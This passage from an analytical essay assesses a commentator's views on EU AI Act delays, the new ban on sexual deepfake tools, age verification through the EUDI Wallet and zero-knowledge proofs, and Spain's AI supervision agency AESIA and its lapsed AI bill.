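| Marking AI output, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
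| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes, only six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. Parliament and the Council gave the "delayed preparation of standards" as a reason for the postponement, which comes close to officially admitting that Llaneza was right. They also blamed the member states for being slow to set up supervisory authorities.

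The Commission also missed the Act's February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The guidelines were still a draft when the omnibus appeared in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The Commission's guidance on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after selling them is now due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first of those duties begins. The new dates do not move if the standards are late again, so companies may have to comply without them unless the EU amends the law once more.

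Raposo (2026) agrees in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the omnibus mostly bought time, but sees the underlying problem as overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems. If that is right, standards alone won't solve it. The two explanations are compatible, since ambitious but vague requirements are also harder to turn into specifications.

Novelli had also warned in 2023 that many details were missing, including the role of the AI Office and how organisations would assess the effects of their systems on fundamental rights. Novelli called the next 24 months critical, and the Commission proposed the postponement in the last of them. The omnibus has since clarified the AI Office's role but postponed the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights.

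Llaneza's claim about the importance of technical standards is too broad. The ban on social scoring needed no harmonised standard, and neither did the SCHUFA judgment or the orders that stopped OpenAI and Worldcoin from processing data. The claim applies much better to rules on how companies must build a product than to rules that forbid a practice or give people rights. Llaneza, who edits technical standards, also has a professional reason to stress their importance. But Llaneza is right that the standards committees matter politically, because their choices determine how strict a requirement like "appropriate" is in practice.

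### Consumer generative AI and sexual deepfakes

Finally, Llaneza criticized the Act for regulating "realities that are already obsolete today" or matters that existing law could handle. Llaneza said the Act was designed for business and state systems and misses generative AI for consumers, "the great challenge ahead of us".

Llaneza gave no examples of obsolete realities. The Commission drafted the Act before ChatGPT existed, but banks still score borrowers and police forces still use facial recognition. Llaneza's point about existing law is stronger. The SCHUFA judgment applied the GDPR to credit scoring without relying on the AI Act. The omnibus makes the risk assessments and audits required by the Digital Services Act the starting point for AI built into the largest platforms. The older laws do not, however, impose a general duty to test and document an AI system before selling it.

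The Act covers consumer AI, but most of the duties aimed directly at it concern disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers have had to tell users that they are dealing with a machine. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* mentions Commission guidelines and a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content to help companies comply. Providers of image and text generators must also mark their output in a machine-readable form, and since 2 December this has applied to older systems too, as Jarovsky explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

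The Act's heavier duties depend largely on what a provider intends its system to be used for. A system sold for ranking job applicants is high-risk, but a general chatbot that someone asks about their debts or health usually is not, even though the answer may affect them just as much. The duties for general-purpose models apply to the model behind the chatbot, but Llaneza was right that the Act focuses mostly on organisations.

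Sexual deepfakes are the clearest example of a consumer use that the original Act did little about. It required people who published deepfakes to label them, which does not help someone whose face appears in a fake nude. Llaneza discussed the problem in the undated article "Victims of artificial intelligence". In the summary published by Science Media Centre Spain, Llaneza argues that no criminal offences cover synthetic pornography, and that Spain lacks the staff and forensic capacity to handle cases quickly. Llaneza proposes allowing these tools only in "professional and virtuous environments", from known developers, and for purposes that are not criminal and do not violate privacy or public order. Llaneza writes that such measures "would be more than enough".

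The claim about criminal law was overstated. In June 2024 a juvenile court in Badajoz held fifteen minors from Almendralejo responsible for twenty offences of degrading treatment and twenty of distributing child pornography, after they spread fake nude images of girls. The pornography offence applied only because the victims were underage, so an adult would have had less protection. Spain still had no specific offence for such images in May 2026, when a bill to create one was before Congress.

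The EU acted after a scandal over Grok, which X users had used to undress women and children in photographs. La Moncloa (2026) cites an estimate that Grok produced more than 3 million nude images in eleven days, 23,000 of them of children. Spain proposed a ban in January 2026, and negotiators agreed to it on 7 May, according to *La Unión Europea acuerda la propuesta de España de prohibir los ‘deepfakes’* (2026), a press release from Spain's Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

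The ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate or sexual material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, as well as systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks it by selling a tool intended for this purpose, or a general tool that foreseeably and repeatably produces such material and lacks adequate safeguards, such as filters or training the model to refuse. Companies may still develop the ability to generate images, and the ban on intimate material does not apply to cartoons.

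This is narrower and more precise than Llaneza's proposal. The EU did not restrict image generators to professionals or require developers to identify themselves in advance. Requiring identification would not have been enough in Grok's case, because its developer was already known. Llaneza's conditions on purpose and professional use would have ruled out what Grok's users did, but they would also have taken image generators away from millions of people who use them harmlessly.

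Llaneza's interest in known developers addresses a weakness of the ban. An authority can fine X, but it will struggle to find the anonymous maker of an undressing app or to recall a free model that people have already downloaded. The ban on using such systems also may not reach many of the people who make the images, because the Act exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. If that exemption covers a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate, the case will depend on criminal law and on the police resources that Llaneza considered inadequate.

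## Digital rights, age checks and AI supervision in Spain

### The Charter of Digital Rights

Llaneza has also taken part in Spanish policymaking. In 2020 the Spanish government set up a group of experts to prepare a Charter of Digital Rights, which it adopted in July 2021. The acknowledgements in Gobierno de España's *Carta de Derechos Digitales* list Llaneza as one of twelve experts, in addition to a coordinator and five rapporteurs. Two ministries and the AEPD also sent representatives.

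Heading 25 of the Charter's 28 is about AI. It calls for AI that respects human dignity, does no harm and does not discriminate, and for systems that are transparent, auditable, explainable and under human supervision. It also says people should be able to request human intervention and to contest automated decisions that affect them personally or financially. The GDPR already gave them much of this last right.

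The Charter is not binding. The Spanish government describes it as a frame of reference for public authorities that creates no new fundamental rights. According to a footnote, the experts did not agree on every point and do not necessarily share all the proposals, so Llaneza's participation does not show what Llaneza thinks about AI.

Two other headings are the right to use a pseudonym online and the protection of minors. These can conflict when a website has to check its users' ages. Llaneza's most detailed comment on Spanish policy is about how to check ages without identifying anyone.

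### How to check a user's age

On 3 February 2026 Pedro Sánchez, then prime minister, announced that Spain would bar children under 16 from social media. Llaneza did not object to age checks, but said any system must protect the privacy of the people it checks. As an example, Llaneza cited a direct message on the social network Bluesky that they could not open without proving their age. Llaneza found fault with all three methods of proof that Bluesky offered.

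The first was a credit card. A child can take a parent's card, and an adult has to trust a company whose security may be poor.

The second was a face scan. Llaneza said this protects minors, but only by letting large corporations scan every user's face. Specialists reply that such systems store only an encrypted pattern of certain points on the face. Llaneza answered that the pattern is enough to recognise the person again anywhere in the world, even if nobody keeps the photograph. This is a good objection to systems that store the pattern. Software that only estimates age doesn't need to store anything, although users can't easily check whether the company deletes the scan. Such software also can't reliably tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, a problem Llaneza did not mention.

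Bluesky's third option was to scan a national identity card. Llaneza pointed out that the AEPD considers it excessive to scan or photocopy these cards, as hotels used to do, and that people need only show them. Llaneza also worried that a larger corporation could buy a start-up like Bluesky and keep all the data.

Llaneza prefers the EUDI Wallet, which can confirm that someone is over 16 without revealing their name. Suppose Lucía, born on 3 March 2010, wants to open a social media account on 5 December 2026. A public authority has already checked Lucía's identity and placed a digital credential in the wallet on their phone. The credential contains Lucía's name and date of birth, and the authority has signed it cryptographically so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.

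The website asks whether the user is at least 16. Lucía approves the request, and the wallet answers with what engineers call a presentation, which can take the form of a QR code. With a zero-knowledge proof, the presentation proves this statement:

"I hold a credential signed by a recognised authority, and the date of birth in it is no later than 5 December 2010."

The website checks the proof against the authority's public key. A valid proof makes it practically certain that the statement is true, without revealing the credential to the website.

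| Party | What it knows | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Authority that issues the credential | Lucía's name and date of birth | That Lucía opened the account |
| Website | That the user is at least 16, and that a recognised authority vouches for it | Lucía's name, date of birth, identity number or face |

Llaneza explained zero-knowledge proof as a trusted third party attesting that someone is old enough, which describes the signature on the credential more than the proof. In a simpler design, the authority signs a separate statement that the user is at least 16, and the user's wallet shows websites only that statement. The websites don't learn the user's name, but the signature is unique, so two websites that receive the same one can tell that they have the same user. A wallet can avoid this by using each signed statement only once, or by using a zero-knowledge proof, which never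 shows the signature.

Llaneza thinks the method can work in Spain because minors can have a national identity card. Spaniards must have one from the age of 14, so they should already have it when they turn 16. Foreign teenagers living in Spain don't have this card and would need a credential based on other records.

Even with the wallet, Lucía could unlock the phone for a younger brother, just as a child can borrow a credit card, although a phone is harder to borrow unnoticed. EU law also makes the wallet voluntary and bars services from disadvantaging people who refuse it, so a social network would have to keep another way of proving age, which might well be one of the three that Llaneza criticised. Llaneza acknowledged that measures like these "are not cheap" but did not say who should pay.

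Llaneza said that the wallet should "theoretically" be available in Spain by the end of 2026. The legal deadline for member states is late December of that year.

The social media ban never became law. On 5 October 2026 Sánchez called an early election, and all the bills before parliament lapsed when it was dissolved. In *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026), the Spanish transparency organisation Civio counts 89 government bills and 220 other proposals, and notes that parliament will debate them again only if someone refiles them. Felipe reports in *Estas son las leyes que decaen con el adelanto electoral* (2026) that the ban lapsed too, and elDiario.es' *Decenas de leyes en el aire por el adelanto electoral* (2026) also lists the protection of minors on social media among the lost measures.

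The conservative PP and the far-right Vox won the election on 29 November. According to PBS News' *Conservative and far-right parties win Spain’s national election, defeating Pedro Sánchez* (2026), they are likely to form a coalition under Alberto Núñez Feijóo once the new parliament meets in December. They could revive the ban but are not obliged to. Llaneza's comment on age checks and their interest in making chief executives personally liable would apply equally to a new version.

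### Whether the evidence supports a ban

Llaneza returned to the subject later in 2026, when Monika Neff Lind and colleagues at the University of California published an article questioning the evidence for banning teenagers from social media. They argued that the experiments on restricting social media had studied adults and found weak or mixed effects. One of the researchers said that 40% of the experiments had found either no effect or harm, such as more loneliness.

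Llaneza (2026) began with the researchers' financial ties. One sits on a YouTube advisory committee, another advises the mental health company Headspace, and Lind has a stake in a company in the same sector. The researchers disclosed these ties, which are a reason to read the article carefully but do not make its conclusions wrong. Llaneza declared no conflicts of interest for her comment, though she has a professional interest in age checks.

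Llaneza's better argument is that the researchers dismissed the experiments as support for a ban because the participants did not include minors, then relied on the same experiments to conclude that restrictions have small or inconsistent effects. If a study of adults can't show that a ban helps teenagers, it can't be used as evidence that a ban doesn't help them. The researchers can still make the weaker claim that nobody has demonstrated a benefit.

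That weaker claim seems right. José César Perales, a psychologist at the University of Granada, noted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A study claims that social media bans for teenagers lack evidence* (2026) that the youngest participants the researchers identified were 16. The experiments therefore included nobody the Spanish ban would have covered. Like Llaneza, Perales thought the article was methodologically weak, but he agreed with its conclusions.

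The effect is small even among adults. Llaneza mentions a 2025 review that found that people who restricted their use scored on average 0.17 standard deviations better than those who did not (g = 0.17). If the scores are normally distributed, about 57% of the people who cut back did better than the average person who did not, compared with 50% if restriction had no effect.

Llaneza finds these data less convincing than a March 2026 ruling in which a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube over the addictive design of their platforms. But a jury in such a case decides whether a company's product harmed the person who sued, which doesn't establish that shutting out everyone under 16 would make teenagers healthier. Companies could also respond to such a verdict by changing the design.

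Asked whether bans are advisable, Llaneza said "on their own, no", because complex problems need several measures. But they saw no reason to reject a measure that helps, even slightly. In their view, a public health precaution requires reasonable indications of harm, proportionality, and no proven effective alternatives, and all three conditions are met here.

The case for a ban is weakest on the last two conditions. A ban has not proved effective either, so the lack of proven alternatives is no reason to prefer it to other untested measures. Josep Maria Suelves, a public health researcher who also criticised the article, thought it more effective and more ethical to limit harmful content and addictive design, according to Science Media Centre Spain. Llaneza's own complaints about infinite scrolling and autoplay also support limiting addictive design. On proportionality, a ban would also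 cut some teenagers off from people who support them, a drawback that Perales raised and Llaneza did not discuss.

### AESIA and the lapsed AI bill

Llaneza does not appear to have commented publicly on AESIA, the agency Spain created to supervise AI, but the agency's history is relevant to her claim that no regulation works without technical implementation. Spain can't write harmonised standards by itself, but it must provide the authorities, procedures and fines that the AI Act leaves to member states.

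The Spanish government approved the statute of AESIA, its AI supervision agency, in August 2023, almost a year before the AI Act entered into force. It explained in the preamble that it wanted to be ready for the obligations to come. The statute, published in Spain's official gazette as BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023), places AESIA in A Coruña, under the ministry responsible for digital policy. It gives the agency a director, two sub-directorates and a general secretariat, staffed by civil servants and contract employees. It also provides for practical guides to help companies meet the EU requirements, which is close to the kind of detail Llaneza asks for.

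The agency took longer to start work. Its staff moved into their offices in A Coruña on 14 February 2025 (esmartcity.es, 2025), twelve days after the AI Act's first prohibitions began to apply. Six members of its governing council represent ministries.

AESIA's *Memoria y Plan Inicial de Actuación* (2024) tasks the agency with supervising, inspecting and sanctioning, as well as encouraging innovation and avoiding overregulation. These aims can conflict, particularly in an agency that belongs to the ministry in charge of promoting AI.

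AESIA's director, Ignasi Belda, said in a January interview that the agency checks products on the market at random and follows up complaints from the public and other authorities (MAPFRE Global Risks, *Ignasi Belda, director of AESIA*, 2026). It also helps run Spain's regulatory sandbox. In June its ideas laboratory, a forum for anticipating the effects of AI, began work on minors and the labour market (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, *El Laboratorio de Ideas de la AESIA abre nuevas líneas de trabajo*, 2026).

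It is less clear whether AESIA can punish anyone. El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) reported in September that the agency had had full power to impose fines since August 2025. But the government acknowledged in *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026) that Spanish law requires an act of parliament to define the infringements, the fines and the procedure before an authority can use such a power. The AI Act's chapter on penalties started to apply in August 2025, which may explain El Plural's date, but it requires member states to make their own rules. The government's account is more convincing, so AESIA probably can't fine companies yet.

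The government sent parliament a bill to fill this gap in May 2026. According to the preamble of the *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026), AESIA would supervise AI systems unless the bill assigns them to another authority. The AEPD would supervise AI used in border control and biometric identification, and the governing council of the judiciary would supervise AI used in the courts. The authorities that already oversee products such as toys, vehicles and medical devices would also supervise the AI in them.

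The bill kept the AI Act's maximum fines for the most serious infringements and capped fines for the least serious at 500,000 euros or 0.5% of turnover. Companies could pay less if they paid promptly or corrected the problem. Llaneza's argument about fines as a business cost would apply to these discounts, although the one for correcting the problem at least rewards a change in conduct.

The bill also went further than the AI Act required. It provided for a public inventory of the AI systems that the national administration uses in its procedures, including those that are not high-risk, and for an "AI delegate" to coordinate compliance and advise on purchases. According to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, the government would have had to define both in a later decree.

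The committee's deadline for amendments was 30 June, and the bill lapsed when parliament was dissolved in October, as González Senosiain (2026) points out in *La IA ya no está en el horizonte*. The campaign went ahead without a national AI law, as Público noted in the headline *La IA irrumpe en la campaña del 29N sin una ley estatal*. When the EU's ban on sexual deepfake tools took effect on 2 December, Spain still lacked the law meant to let its own authorities fine offenders.

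AI in Spain remains regulated. The AI Act binds companies directly, the AEPD can still enforce the GDPR, and the Commission supervises the models behind the main chatbots. According to González Senosiain, a rule that took effect on the day Sánchez called the election requires employers to explain in writing the algorithms they use in decisions about each person's job. People whom an employer has profiled may find this rule more useful than the AI supervision agency in A Coruña.

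The delay will matter more when the high-risk duties begin in December 2027. The government approved a first draft of its bill in March 2025, and the text took more than 14 months to reach parliament. If the next government starts again in January 2027 and works at the same pace, its bill will reach parliament in March 2028, three months after the duties begin. That government could save most of that time by filing the old text again.
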